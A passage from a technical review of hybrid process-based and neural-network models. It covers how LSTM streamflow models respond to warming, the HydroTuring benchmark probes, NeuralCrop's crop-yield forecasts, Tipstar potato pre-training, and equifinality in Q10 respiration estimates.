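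The LSTM was the most accurate model on held-out years, with an average Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency of 0.86, compared with 0.79 for the best of three process-based models. With warming, the process-based models predicted less total flow in all 15 watersheds, while the LSTM predicted more in six.

The researchers rejected an argument that the LSTM could be right. The argument is that in a warmer winter, more water runs off as rain in the cold months, when little of it can evaporate, so less is left to evaporate in summer. But studies of real rivers have linked warming to a smaller share of precipitation reaching the river, and a similar network predicted rising flow even in some places with hardly any snow.

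They then trained a version of the LSTM to predict evapotranspiration as a second output, using the results of a process-based model as the training target. The network learned to do this almost perfectly but still predicted rising streamflow in about as many watersheds as before. As in the earlier carbon example, nothing required the two outputs to agree. Adding soil moisture as a third output increased the number of watersheds where it predicted rising streamflow.

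Another version of the network received evapotranspiration from a process-based model as an input. When that model was SAC-SMA, which US forecasters use, the network no longer predicted a rise in any of the 15 rivers, and its accuracy on held-out years did not fall. With the other two models, it predicted a rise in more rivers than before. The seasonal pattern of SAC-SMA's evapotranspiration was also the closest to satellite estimates. A network can apparently learn a good response from a process-based model this way, but the modeller has to know which model to trust.

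Training on more data also helped. An LSTM trained on 531 basins across the United States predicted rising flow in only 27 of them, or 5%, compared with 40% in California. All 27 are in the West, and 17 have some permanent snow or ice, where extra meltwater could temporarily raise the flow.

### How much water does four degrees take?

A model can predict the right direction of change but be badly wrong about the amount. The 2024 study tests the amount, which depends on potential evapotranspiration, the water that would return to the air if the ground always had enough.

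Hydrologists estimate potential evapotranspiration in several ways. The Hamon method uses only temperature and day length. The Priestley–Taylor method starts from net radiation, the energy available at the surface, and uses temperature to calculate how much of that energy goes into evaporation. The two gave nearly the same totals around the Great Lakes under today's climate, but they diverge under warming. If a day warms from 10 to 14 °C, the Hamon estimate rises by 28%, while the Priestley–Taylor estimate rises by about 10% if radiation stays the same. Most hydrologists consider the smaller increase more realistic, because warming alone does not bring more sunshine.

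Wi and Steinschneider compared three process-based models with an LSTM, a mass-conserving LSTM and a new network called MC-LSTM-PET. They trained each model twice, once with each estimate as an input. They then added 4 °C to the temperatures, recalculated the estimates and left the rest of the weather unchanged. A model that has learned how evaporation affects a river should predict much less water loss with the Priestley–Taylor estimates.

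With the Hamon estimate, all the models agreed fairly well, with median losses of average flow between 17% and 25%. With the Priestley–Taylor estimate, the process-based models predicted losses of only 6–9%, but the ordinary LSTM still predicted 20%. The LSTM hardly used this better estimate, though it was among its inputs, because temperature had worked just as well during training.

The mass-conserving LSTM did not respond much to the choice of estimate either. It predicted smaller streamflow losses than the process-based models with one estimate and larger losses with the other. Mass conservation requires the missing water to go somewhere, and the trash cell can accept any amount, so the water budget closes whether the predicted loss of streamflow is 7% or 20%.

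### A limit on the trash cell

MC-LSTM-PET adds one rule. If the network sends more water to the trash cell in a day than the potential evapotranspiration, the surplus goes back to the river. When the trash cell gets 6 mm on a day when the air could take up 4 mm, 2 mm return to the stream. The predicted flow is therefore

$$y_t = \sum_{d=1}^{D-1} h_{d,t} + \max(0,\ h_{D,t} - \text{PET}_t),$$

where D is the number of cells and the last one is the trash cell.

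This was enough to change the response. Of the three Great Lakes networks, only MC-LSTM-PET lost considerably less water with the Priestley–Taylor estimate than with the other, and it stayed close to the process-based models with both estimates. It also had the smallest long-term bias in streamflow and otherwise scored about the same as the ordinary LSTM.

The rule also brought the amount of water in the trash cell closer to evapotranspiration estimates from GLEAM, a dataset based on satellite observations. The mass-conserving LSTM had median Kling–Gupta scores of 0.53–0.57 against GLEAM, and on some days its trash cell took in two to five times GLEAM's estimate. MC-LSTM-PET did about as well as the two best process-based models, which scored around 0.8. Some of this agreement arises because GLEAM also relies on Priestley–Taylor estimates.

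The same caution applies to the warming test. Process-based models also limit evapotranspiration to the potential amount, so a network with the same limit was likely to resemble them. Nobody can yet check the 6–9% against a real river, so the support for the lower figure comes from the physics of evaporation. The test mainly shows which networks can follow that physics.

The limit causes errors where water leaves a catchment in other ways. If farmers pump 50 mm a year out of the basin, or groundwater seeps into the next valley, the model counts part of that water as river flow. Such losses are probably small around the Great Lakes, but they may not be in dry regions.

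### What 531 basins taught the national network

The regional LSTM may have overreacted because its training data came only from around the Great Lakes and included no warm climates. Wi and Steinschneider therefore ran the same test on the national LSTM, which was trained on 531 basins from Florida's latitude to the Canadian border. Its inputs don't include potential evapotranspiration, but they do include temperature, radiation and humidity, which provide nearly everything needed to calculate it. For 29 basins near the Great Lakes, the national LSTM predicted a median loss of 25%, even more than the regional one.

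To find out why, the researchers compared pairs of basins with nearly the same precipitation. When one basin was 4 °C warmer than the other, its streamflow was about 20% lower on average, close to what the network predicted. But the warmer basin also received about 9% more sunlight, and its potential evapotranspiration was about 20% higher. Warming the air by 4 °C without changing the sunlight raises potential evapotranspiration by only 9–14%. The network had learned how streamflow differs between cool basins and warm, sunny ones, and it applied the whole difference to a basin that had only become warmer.

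Training on a larger and more varied set of basins did fix other problems. Some of a network's inputs describe the long-term climate, such as the average temperature and the share of precipitation that falls as snow. When the researchers updated these inputs to match the warming, all three Great Lakes networks predicted unrealistic increases in flow at 15–40% of the sites, while the national network's predictions barely changed. The national network's estimates of how much earlier in the year flow arrives when there is less snow were also closer to those of the process-based models, although the process-based estimates differ and the right answer is uncertain.

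The researchers point out that raising the temperature alone creates combinations of weather that the networks were not trained on, whereas real warming would also change humidity, radiation and storms. Some of the excessive loss may therefore come from the artificial test. This is a fair reason to doubt the exact figures, but it is less of a defence of the networks, because a network used for climate projections should handle new combinations of weather.

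### HydroTuring's 37 experiments

A streamflow score can't reveal these errors, so Li and colleagues collected tests that can in a benchmark called HydroTuring. Version 0.1.0, current in November 2026, contains 37 probes, each a small controlled experiment with a pass mark. Of these, 24 concern water, seven energy and six the movement of water in channels. The program generates new weather for every run, so a model can't memorise the cases. Many probes run a model twice with one difference, such as warmer air or an extra storm, and compare the results.

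To test the benchmark's probes, the team built 18 reference models that obey the relevant law and 59 with a deliberate fault. One faulty model, for example, calculates storage as whatever balances the water budget, so its budget balances perfectly but its amounts of stored water are impossible. The benchmark includes only probes that pass the sound models and fail the faulty ones assigned to them.

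Only 11 of the 37 probes could be run on the flood-forecasting LSTM from the storm test described earlier. Most of the others need evapotranspiration, storage or heat as outputs, and the LSTM predicts only runoff, so whether it conserves water is unknown. It passed five probes. For example, it did not respond to storms before they happened, and it predicted more runoff from a wet catchment than from a dry one. It failed six, including the enlarged storm, and the table shows the other five failures.

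| Experiment | What the LSTM predicted | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Air 3 °C warmer, same rain | Runoff fell by 0.088 mm per mm of added evaporative demand | At least 0.10 |
| 120 mm storm added on one day | Runoff later dropped 0.18 mm a day below the run without the storm | No drop |
| Snow replaced by the same amount of rain | Runoff changed by 8.4% of the rain | At most 5% |
| Two years without rain | Runoff stayed near 0.3 mm a day | Must keep falling |
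| Same month in hourly and in daily steps | Runoff differed by 73.8% of the precipitation | At most 10% |

The hourly test comes close to misusing the network, which was trained on daily data and has no input for the length of a time step. The result for added rain is stronger evidence of a flaw because judging it requires no exact threshold. Extra rain can raise later runoff or leave it unchanged, but not reduce it. Yokoo's network made a similar error when it predicted a smaller spring flood after more winter snow.

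The invented catchment and the stand-in inputs may explain part of these failures, as they may for the enlarged storm. In an early run with another model, a reasonable choice for one missing input changed two verdicts.

Process-based models passed 76% of the probes that could be run on them, only slightly more than the 74% the AI models passed. None of the models that report a full budget lost more than about 4% of the water over a long run, but one model stored 363 mm of water in soil that can hold 320 mm, and another evaporated 27% more than the weather allowed. Twenty of 27 models ignored irrigation, showing no change in any part of the budget when the probe withdrew 380 mm of water over ten years.

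### Too strong in one test, too weak in another

The Great Lakes study found that LSTMs lose too much water under warming, while HydroTuring found that one loses too little. The studies use different units, so comparing them requires a common scale. Suppose a catchment has 700 mm of potential evapotranspiration and 400 mm of streamflow a year. Warming that raises potential evapotranspiration by 11.5% adds about 80 mm of demand. A 20% loss of streamflow is also 80 mm, or 1 mm for every mm of added demand. The process-based models' 6–9% loss works out to 0.3 to 0.45 mm per mm. The LSTM in HydroTuring lost 0.088 mm per mm, while an exact simple model of the same catchment lost 0.20. The LSTM results therefore differ by about a factor of ten, and the errors go in opposite directions.

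The most likely reason is that the networks learned the effect of climate from different inputs. An LSTM trained on many basins can link a dry river to its daily weather or to its fixed description, such as a high average temperature, and either link fits the training data. The national LSTM linked the effect to daily weather, and its predictions were nearly the same whether or not the researchers updated the description. The network in HydroTuring linked part of the effect to the description, so its response was weak when the probe warmed only the daily air. The response became stronger when Li and colleagues let the description change with the weather.

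The two studies also use different standards. Wi and Steinschneider compared networks with process-based models on real catchments, while HydroTuring sets a minimum response on an invented one. The LSTM fell narrowly short of that minimum in three of five runs, and its response was always in the right direction, so "too weak" is a milder criticism than "too strong". Still, the two findings are more compatible than they seem. Several responses to heat fit past streamflow about equally well, so the size of the response a network learns depends partly on its inputs and training set. The 2025 study of functional realism mentioned earlier found that even the direction can be wrong over short periods.

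A water manager can't correct an error like this by subtracting a fixed amount. The manager would first have to run the warming test on the particular network and its inputs to find out which way it errs.

### Process equations inside the network

Another approach is to build more hydrology into the network, which leaves it fewer ways to be wrong. In *Process-Aware AI for Rainfall–Runoff Modeling*, Farmani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) started from a single water store with learned gates and added processes one by one. They gave the soil a maximum capacity, made drainage depend on soil wetness, and limited how fast rain can soak in. Evapotranspiration can't exceed the potential amount, as in MC-LSTM-PET, and it falls as the soil dries.

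They tested the versions on 15 American catchments, using a skill score based on the Kling–Gupta efficiency. The median score rose from about 0.62 for the simplest store to 0.77 for the most detailed, compared with 0.80 for an LSTM. The best version for each catchment beat the LSTM in seven of the 15, but picking the best of 20 versions gives the stores an advantage. The LSTM was also weaker than it could have been, because the researchers trained a separate one for each catchment, using only rain and potential evapotranspiration, instead of training one on hundreds of basins.

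The most useful single addition was an exit at the bottom of the soil, through which water drains to deep groundwater and never reaches the river. In the simplest store, it raised the median from 0.62 to 0.73. It helped most in dry and snowy basins and made predictions worse in rainy ones. Although the exit is named for a physical process, it does the same job as a trash cell. If the recorded precipitation is too high, the model can send the surplus to deep groundwater, and nobody can tell from the streamflow record whether that water seeped away or never fell.

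The largest test of this approach is global. Ji, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct hydrologic response patterns and trends worldwide revealed by physics-embedded learning*, used a differentiable version of HBV, one of the three process-based models in the Great Lakes study. A neural network estimates HBV's parameters from the properties of each small basin. HBV's equations then compute the runoff, and a routing model simulates its flow down the rivers. The team used records from 4,746 basins smaller than 50,000 square kilometres, then tested the model on 61 large rivers that it had not trained on.

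In the 28 rivers with little human influence, the model's estimates of average annual runoff were off by a mean of 32 mm, compared with 62 and 75 mm for two established global models. In the other 33 rivers, the errors were 42, 52 and 93 mm, respectively. All of these models conserve water, so the improvement came from learning the parameters from thousands of basins.

The model also better reproduced how the share of precipitation reaching a river drifts over the decades. Its R² for this drift was above 0.4 for the 28 rivers, while the established models mostly stayed below 0.13. It is encouraging that a constrained model can follow real changes in climate, because this is closer to a proper test of warming than adding 4 °C by hand, but much of the variation remains unexplained. The paper's maps show the share of water lost to evapotranspiration shifting by as much as 20% in 20 years in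 some regions. These are model estimates, since nobody measures evapotranspiration over whole continents.

HydroTuring includes a version of this differentiable model. The model passed the warming and extreme-rain tests, which the LSTM failed. It also passed the three budget tests it could take, but failed six other tests. In one, its runoff totaled 10,040 mm, although only 8,686 mm of rain had fallen. In another, replacing snow with the same amount of rain reduced its runoff by more than a third of that amount, a much larger error than the LSTM's 8.4%.

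The benchmark's mass-conserving networks, which belong to the same family as the stores of Farmani and colleagues, can balance the water budget and still respond implausibly to storms. Li and colleagues tested five copies of one network, saved at different points in its training, and all five closed the budget to within 0.001% of the precipitation. An early copy failed two other probes, and a copy from about a hundred times later in the training failed six. In the later copy, enlarging a storm raised runoff by 1.17 times the added rain, and a storm produced less runoff from a wet catchment than from a dry one.

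## Crop yield forecasts when the process model is itself wrong

The remedies described so far depend on process equations that are at least roughly right, but the equations in large crop models are wrong for some seasons. After a very wet spring, for example, many of these models predict a normal or good harvest where farmers had a bad one. Pre-training on such a model, or penalising departures from its equations, would teach a network the same mistake. Lin and colleagues' *NeuralCrop* instead replaces the doubtful parts of a crop model with neural networks and corrects them with field measurements.

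### Crop models for the whole world

A global gridded crop model divides the world's farmland into cells and simulates the crop in each cell, day by day, from local weather, soil, sowing date and fertiliser. LPJmL, which NeuralCrop builds on, uses half-degree cells, about 55 by 37 km at the latitude of Paris. To compare the simulated yields with official statistics, researchers average them over counties or countries, giving more weight to cells with more cropland.

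According to ISIpedia's *Global food markets are inter-connected*, researchers use crop models to estimate how rising carbon dioxide and temperatures affect yields, and the models' accuracy differs between countries and crops. Economists and food security researchers use these estimates to forecast prices and hunger, so a bias in the crop models carries over to their forecasts.

Some of a process model's bias comes from its settings. In the 2026 yield benchmark, Kallenberg and colleagues ran LPJmL with its default farm management and treated every field as rain-fed, to match the other models' assumptions. For an irrigated field, LPJmL would then simulate droughts that didn't affect the real crop. Other errors are in the equations, and better settings can't remove those.

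### Thirteen models in extreme seasons

Auer, De Maeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Global gridded crop models underestimate yield losses from climatic extremes*, compared 13 of these models with past yields of maize, soybean, winter wheat and rice. They first removed the long-term trend from each record, because better varieties and farming raise yields whatever the weather. Then they looked at how much yields fell during extreme heat, drought, both together, and extremely wet conditions.

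A model equally likely to err in either direction would underestimate about half of the losses. In wet extremes, the best model underestimated 83% of them and the worst 95%, and many models predicted no loss at all. In heat or drought alone, the models usually predicted a loss but underestimated its size. *Global gridded crop models underestimate yield responses to droughts and heatwaves* (Heinicke et al., 2022) had reported the same bias. When heat and drought came together, the models underestimated 38–77% of losses, so some exaggerated losses more often than they understated them.

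These models probably fail in wet years because most of them let water limit growth only when there is too little of it. If a water-stress factor averages 0.8 in a normal season and 1 in a wet one, the model predicts 25% more growth, all else equal. On a real farm, waterlogged roots run out of oxygen and fungal diseases spread. LPJmL has no equations for waterlogging.

A supplement to Auer and colleagues' paper breaks the results down by crop. For winter wheat in wet extremes, most models' predicted changes centre on zero, and two models, one of them SIMPLACE-LINTUL5, typically predict a gain. The wheat biomass network AgriPINN was trained on simulations from the same framework and crop model, so neither its training data nor its penalty would have reflected the harm that too much water can do to a crop.

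The reference yields are estimates that combine official statistics with satellite data, so some of the disagreement may come from them. But the bias remained when the researchers kept only the five largest producers of each crop, where statistics tend to be better. LPJmL was also far from the worst model. The typical winter wheat loss it simulated in heat and drought was close to the reference, although it overestimated soybean losses.

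Climate researchers often take the median of several models' predictions to cancel out individual errors. Auer and colleagues found that the median performed poorly in extremes. For example, if a wet spring cuts the harvest by 20% and five models predict losses of 22%, 8%, 5%, 2% and 0%, the median is only 5% because four of the models underestimate the loss.

### Which parts of LPJmL the networks replace

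Lin and colleagues rewrote LPJmL's crop equations in Julia, a programming language that supports differentiable models. They then put networks into four parts of the model:

- **Photosynthesis.** LPJmL calculates one rate limited by light and another limited by Rubisco, the enzyme that captures carbon dioxide, and combines the two. One network now predicts the Rubisco capacity, which LPJmL calculated with an empirical formula. Another predicts λ, the ratio of carbon dioxide inside the leaf to that in the air, which LPJmL found by a slow trial-and-error search. The equation that combines the two rates stays.
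- **Growth of the organs.** LPJmL divides new carbon among roots, leaves, grain and a reserve using fixed rules. A network replaces these rules entirely and predicts each store's daily change.
- **Decay in the soil.** The equations for the decay of dead plants and soil organic matter stay. Networks replace only the formula for how temperature and moisture speed up the decay.
- **Soil water.** The daily water balance stays, and a network calculates two of its terms, snowmelt and evaporation from bare soil.

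The remaining equations limit what the networks can do. LPJmL combines the light-limited rate $J_E$ and the Rubisco-limited rate $J_C$ as

$$A = \frac{J_E + J_C - \sqrt{(J_E+J_C)^2 - 4\theta J_E J_C}}{2\theta},$$

where θ is a constant between 0 and 1 that sets how sharply the model switches between the two limits. With θ = 0.7, a light limit of 10 and a Rubisco limit of 6 give a rate of 4.7. If the network predicted an absurd Rubisco limit of 1,000, the rate would still be only 9.97, because light would limit it. (The network for λ can still shift the light limit itself.)

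The decay equations have a similar safeguard. Each day a store of soil carbon loses the fraction $1-e^{-kf}$ of its contents, where k is a constant and f is the network's output. As long as f isn't negative, that fraction lies between 0 and 1, so no store can lose more carbon than it holds.

LPJmL puts whatever carbon the other organs don't receive into the reserve, so the total always matches the plant's growth. NeuralCrop loses this guarantee because a network predicts the change in each store, and those changes could add up to 11 grams of carbon when the plant has gained only 10. Lin and colleagues discourage this with a soft constraint, a penalty for mismatches between the organs' total and the accumulated biomass.

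They also tested how much of the water balance to replace. A network that predicted the whole daily change in soil water gave overly smooth curves and drifted away from LPJmL's simulations, especially in conditions outside its training data. The version with two learned terms, snowmelt and evaporation, followed rapid changes better. They chose these terms empirically, because replacing other or additional terms often made long simulations unstable. Since they used LPJmL's output as the truth, the comparison shows which version copies LPJmL best, and another version might match real soils better.

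### From simulated fields to flux towers

NeuralCrop follows the familiar order of pre-training on simulations and fine-tuning on measurements:

1. The researchers ran LPJmL for 5,000 simulated years without farming and another 390 years with historical land use, until the soil's stores of carbon, nitrogen and water had settled. NeuralCrop can't do this itself because it doesn't simulate natural vegetation, so it starts from these stores.
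2. They pre-trained all the networks on LPJmL's output for winter wheat in 2016 and 2017 and for spring wheat and maize in 2016. The carbon penalty applied in this step.
3. They fine-tuned the model on flux towers, using photosynthesis, respiration and soil water. The European wheat data came from 12 towers with 76 seasons of wheat, and the American maize data from 10 towers with 26 seasons of maize.

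The model simulates a full 365 days before each weight update, so the networks learn how an error in spring affects the crop in July. When the researchers updated the weights after each simulated day instead, the error swung up and down throughout training.

The third step froze every network that had no matching measurements. The towers don't measure the mass of roots, leaves or grain, so the network that divides growth among the organs still copies LPJmL. If LPJmL sends too much of a drought-stricken plant's carbon to the grain, NeuralCrop will do the same. The fine-tuning also dropped the carbon penalty, so once the tower data have changed the daily photosynthesis, nothing requires the carbon in the organs to add up to the new total.

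The tower data also cannot fully separate the effects of λ and the Rubisco capacity, because photosynthesis depends on both and an error in one can offset an error in the other.

The table shows the errors of models that the researchers trained separately for four tower sites. The photosynthesis errors are RMSEs in grams of carbon per square metre per day, and the soil water errors are in millimetres.

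| Crop and site | Photosynthesis, NeuralCrop | Photosynthesis, LPJmL | Soil water, NeuralCrop | Soil water, LPJmL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat, Switzerland | 1.53 | 2.51 | 22.2 | 30.6 |
| Rice, South Korea | 1.42 | 2.83 | 37.3 | 37.7 |
| Soybean, Missouri | 1.38 | 2.85 | 17.6 | 17.9 |
| Maize, Nebraska | 1.62 | 2.06 | 14.5 | 14.9 |

Fine-tuning greatly improved predictions of photosynthesis but hardly changed those of soil water, except in Switzerland. Each model had trained on measurements from its own site, with only the last year held back, so these scores mostly show that the networks can fit a field they were trained on.

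### Yields in Europe and the Corn Belt

Yields are a harder test because NeuralCrop was not trained on yield data. Lin and colleagues compared its yield forecasts for 2000–2019 with official statistics. For each region, they removed the trend and calculated the correlation between predicted and reported yields across years.

In the March 2026 version of the paper, NeuralCrop had a higher correlation than LPJmL in 66% of 800 European wheat regions and 71% of 677 maize counties in the US Corn Belt. In the earlier version, the figures were 62% of 775 regions and 53% of 680 counties. The maize result therefore depends noticeably on details that changed between the versions. Neighbouring counties also share much of their weather, so the 677 counties provide far fewer than 677 independent tests.

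The earlier version gives a better idea of the size of the gains. In Europe, the correlation rose by more than 0.2 in 19% of regions and fell by more than 0.2 in 4%. In the Corn Belt, the figures were 15% and 8%. The largest gains were in France, where the median correlation rose from 0.03 to 0.37. Other global crop models also did badly there. France and its neighbours have many of the towers used for fine-tuning. In the United States, the gains were in the north and south of the Corn Belt, near the towers in Minnesota and Missouri. LPJmL remained better in Iowa and Ohio, which have none.

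This pattern suggests that the measurements caused the improvement and that NeuralCrop would gain less in regions without towers. Most of the world's farmland is far from a tower. The tower records also cover many of the same years as the yield statistics, so the yield test isn't a forecast of unseen seasons.

NeuralCrop's lead over other crop models is smaller. The researchers compared it with the median of eight other global models for 2000–2016. In the March 2026 version, NeuralCrop is ahead in 53% of the maize counties according to a caption, but in 422 of 677 (62%) according to the text. It was ahead in only four of nine states for maize, and in 19 of 26 countries for European wheat.

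In the abstract of the first version, Lin and colleagues wrote that NeuralCrop outperforms state-of-the-art global models, but in the March 2026 abstract they claim comparable accuracy, which fits the maize results better. The stronger claim is still in their abstract for a May 2026 conference, which they updated in the same month.

Speed is a clearer advantage in large simulations. NeuralCrop simulated 14,157 cells over 20 years in 91 seconds on one graphics card, while LPJmL took about two hours on 128 processor cores. For a single cell, NeuralCrop took 46 seconds and LPJmL took half a second.

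### Wet years and droughts

Correlation does not measure the size of the swings between good and bad years. Suppose yields fall by 30% in one year, rise by 10% in another and stay level in a third. A model that predicts −3%, +1% and 0% has a perfect correlation, although it predicts only a tenth of the loss. The counts above therefore largely fail to reflect the bias that Auer and colleagues found.

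Lin and colleagues also compared the yield changes themselves, after sorting the seasons by an index of how far rainfall exceeded or fell short of potential evapotranspiration. In the wettest seasons, the process-based models predicted gains where reported yields had fallen. NeuralCrop reduced this error but didn't remove it. In droughts, where process-based models tend to understate the losses, NeuralCrop slightly overstated them. For a government planning food reserves, overstating a loss is usually less harmful than understating it, but an insurer setting premiums would want to avoid both errors.

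In 2016, heavy rain, a lack of oxygen in the soil and disease ruined much of the wheat in central and northern France, but LPJmL predicted higher yields than normal. After pre-training, NeuralCrop also missed the losses. After fine-tuning, it predicted losses in northern France, although smaller ones than farmers reported. Fine-tuning did not change the equations, so the improvement must have come from the tower measurements.

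NeuralCrop still has no equations for waterlogging or disease. Soil moisture is one of the inputs to the network that predicts λ, so the network could learn from the tower data that photosynthesis drops when the soil is very wet. Using that correlation in place of the missing processes would help on poorly drained, diseased fields but mislead on a wet field that the farmer had drained and sprayed. Several of the European towers were also running in 2016, so the fine-tuning data may have included that season.

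A hybrid model can only correct errors in quantities that its neural networks calculate. For example, if LPJmL's equations make wheat mature two weeks too early in a warm spring, a network that adjusts photosynthesis can partly make up for the lost growth, but the predicted maturity date will still be wrong.

### From Europe to the Great Plains

Lin and colleagues also tested whether a model fine-tuned on European wheat works in the United States. The test covers eight wheat states from Montana to Texas for 2000–2007. It was in the main text of the first version but is only in the supplement of the March 2026 version.

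NeuralCrop had higher correlations with reported yields than LPJmL in six of the eight states and similar ones in the other two. A plain network trained on European wheat did worse than NeuralCrop in all eight. As with the grapevine models in California and Vermont, the model with process equations transferred better to a new region. The networks inside NeuralCrop are also ReLU networks, which extrapolate in straight lines, but the equations around them limit the effect of a bad output.

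The plain network was a weak baseline, though. It was a multilayer perceptron, a simple neural network with no memory of earlier conditions in the season. The paper doesn't report its inputs or its accuracy in Europe, so it may have been poor even before it was applied to American cells. NeuralCrop also started with LPJmL's simulated soils for each American cell, along with local sowing dates and the warmth that local varieties need to mature. A fairer baseline would be an LSTM with the same local information, pre-trained on LPJmL's simulations.

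The comparison with LPJmL is more informative because LPJmL also has the right local inputs. It suggests that some of what the networks learned from 12 European towers holds outside Europe. But the test stops in 2007, while the researchers' other yield comparisons run to 2016 or 2019, and it again measures only whether the predictions put good and bad years in the right order.

### Potatoes on 303 trial plots and one farm

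In a smaller study, *Integrating processed-based models and machine learning for crop yield prediction*, Kallenberg, Maestrini and colleagues (2023) tested whether pre-training on an imperfect crop model helps on real fields. They ran Tipstar, a Dutch model of potato growth that accounts for water and nitrogen, with default settings from earlier Dutch data and didn't calibrate it. They then pre-trained a convolutional network on about 86,000 simulated harvests, covering seven locations, 32 years and 32 soil types. The network reproduced Tipstar's yields with an RMSE of 5.1 tonnes of fresh potatoes per hectare.

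The first test took place entirely in simulation. The researchers pre-trained the network on peat soils and fine-tuned it for sandy soils, where yields respond differently to water. Its error on sand was 10.3 tonnes before fine-tuning and 7.6 after fine-tuning on only 50 sandy examples. A plain network trained on the same 50 had an error of 11.2. With 200 examples, the pre-trained network's error was 7.4 and the plain network's was 11.0. The plain network needed 1,000 examples to reach 7.5, and the pre-trained network's error with that many was 7.2.

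Tipstar also simulated the sandy-soil harvests used as ground truth, so this test supports pre-training only where the simulator is right.

The second test used data from real potato crops. One dataset came from 303 plots in 36 field experiments between 1994 and 2003, in which agronomists had varied the sowing date, planting density, fertiliser and irrigation. The other came from 77 commercial fields on one farm near Wageningen between 2015 and 2020. The researchers predicted each year's yields with models fine-tuned on the other years. They also fitted a linear regression on four inputs that experts had chosen: how early the variety matures, the sowing date, and the average rainfall and temperature from May to August. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual yields.

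| Model | Field trials | Commercial fields |
|---|---|---|
| Tipstar, uncalibrated | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Network pre-trained on Tipstar | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Plain network | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| Linear regression | 0.64 | 0.72 |

Pre-training greatly improved the network on the field trials, where the plain version had learned almost nothing, but it hardly improved the correlation on the commercial fields. On both datasets, the pre-trained network had a lower correlation than both Tipstar, the simulator it had copied, and a regression with four inputs. The regression's RMSE was 8.9 tonnes on the trials and 9.8 on the commercial fields, compared with 15.8 and 14.1 for the plain network. Kallenberg and colleagues call the pre-trained network competitive with Tipstar, which is fair for the trials but generous for the commercial fields.

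A likely reason for the poor result is the small number of seasons. Fields on one farm share the same weather, so fine-tuning on five of the farm's six years gave the network about 64 fields but only five growing seasons. That is little data for a network with thousands of weights, whereas the regression had only a handful of numbers to fit. The experts' choice of inputs also supplied knowledge about potatoes, in a much simpler form than a crop model does.

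Tipstar systematically underestimated the commercial yields, perhaps because its default settings came from older data, and fine-tuning did correct this. But the researchers could have corrected it more simply by measuring Tipstar's average shortfall in the farm's other years and adding it to each prediction. That would have removed most of the bias. Because adding the same amount to every forecast doesn't change the correlation, it would also have kept the correlation near 0.63, compared with 0.39 for the fine-tuned network.

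## Respiration models that are right for the wrong reason

In NeuralCrop, two networks feed the same photosynthesis equation, so an error in one can offset an error in the other. A simpler equation, for respiration, shows exactly how far this can go. Plants and soil microbes release more carbon dioxide when it is warm, and ecologists often describe this with

$$R = R_b \cdot Q_{10}^{(T-T_{ref})/10},$$

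where T is the air temperature and $Q_{10}$ is the factor by which respiration rises with every 10 °C of warming. $R_b$ is the base respiration, the rate at a reference temperature $T_{ref}$, here 15 °C. It changes with the season and with moisture, but ecologists don't know the exact relationship, so modellers like to leave it to a neural network. Training then fits the network's weights and $Q_{10}$ together. The resulting hybrid can predict respiration accurately and still be wrong about both factors.

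### Any Q10 will fit

Suppose the true base respiration is 2 units and the true $Q_{10}$ is 1.5. At 25 °C, 10 degrees above the reference temperature, respiration is 2 × 1.5 = 3 units. A base respiration of 1 unit and a $Q_{10}$ of 3 also give 3 units.

For this to work at every temperature, the false base respiration has to change with temperature. If q is the true $Q_{10}$ and c is any other positive number, then

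$$R_b \cdot q^{(T-T_{ref})/10} = \left[R_b\left(\frac{q}{c}\right)^{(T-T_{ref})/10}\right] c^{(T-T_{ref})/10}.$$

The expression in square brackets is the compensating base respiration. A flexible network can learn it if temperature is among its inputs, and the hybrid then fits every measurement with c in place of the true value. With c = 3, the numbers are:

| Temperature | Base respiration, $Q_{10}$ = 1.5 | Base respiration, $Q_{10}$ = 3 | Respiration in both models |
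|---|---|---|---|
| 5 °C | 2 | 4 | 1.33 |
| 15 °C | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 25 °C | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Even a $Q_{10}$ of 0.5, which would mean that warmth slows respiration, fits just as well. More measurements of respiration can't remove this equifinality.

The errors cancel only where the network has learned the compensation. At 35 °C the true respiration is 4.5, and the false model would need a base respiration of 0.5 to match it. If the hottest training day was 25 °C, the network has to extrapolate. If its estimate of base respiration stays at 1 above 25 °C, the model predicts 9. If the estimate continues in a straight line, as in a ReLU network, the model predicts about 2.8.

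Treating the fitted $Q_{10}$ as a biological property is risky even without extrapolation. A researcher who copied the $Q_{10}$ of 3 into a climate model with a fixed base respiration would predict that 4 °C of warming raises respiration by 55%, when the true figure is 18%. AgriPINN's hidden quantities have a similar weakness, because only their product affects growth. The grapevine hybrid's parameters also need careful interpretation, because its network takes temperature as an input and sets the parameters of a temperature equation.

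### Synthetic respiration with a known answer

The true $Q_{10}$ of a real field is unknown, so researchers test their methods on synthetic data. For a 2022 book chapter, Reichstein, Kraft and colleagues calculated respiration from measured temperatures, a $Q_{10}$ of 1.5 and a base respiration that follows the yearly course of sunlight. The tutorial for EasyHybrid, a software package for hybrid models, uses this dataset. The first record, from the night of 1 January 2003, has a temperature of 2.1 °C, a base respiration of 1.43 and a respiration of 0.84. A $Q_{10}$ of 3 and a base respiration of 3.49 would give the same respiration.

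Cohrs, Varando and colleagues (2024), in *Causal hybrid modeling with double machine learning*, followed this design with temperatures from a flux tower in Neustift, Austria. They drew 100 samples at each of several dataset sizes and trained a hybrid model on each sample. When the network received air temperature and the seasonal inputs, the average estimate of $Q_{10}$ was between 2.1 and 2.3 at every size, and the estimates varied widely. When it received only the seasonal inputs, the estimates converged on 1.5 as the datasets grew.

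The estimates of $Q_{10}$ gathered above 2, even though any positive value would have fitted. Cohrs and colleagues attribute this to the starting value of $Q_{10}$, the first steps of training and the network's inductive biases, none of which reflects the soil. They warn that researchers could mistake such a range for a valid estimate.

Withholding temperature from the network is the simplest remedy, but it assumes that temperature affects respiration only through $Q_{10}$. The synthetic data were generated this way. If warm weeks also increased the number of microbes in a real soil, the network could not represent this, and the estimated $Q_{10}$ would include part of the effect.

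Regularisation, which restricts what a network can learn, had mixed effects. Cohrs and colleagues used dropout, which randomly switches off units, as described for the lake models. It brought the estimates closer to 1.5 when the network received temperature as an input, but when the network received only the season, it made the method substantially overestimate $Q_{10}$ on small datasets.

### Estimating Q10 first

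Their own remedy is to estimate $Q_{10}$ separately, using double machine learning, a method from econometrics. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so log $Q_{10}$ becomes the slope of a straight line. The procedure has four steps:

1. One model predicts the logarithm of respiration from the season, and another predicts the temperature from the season.
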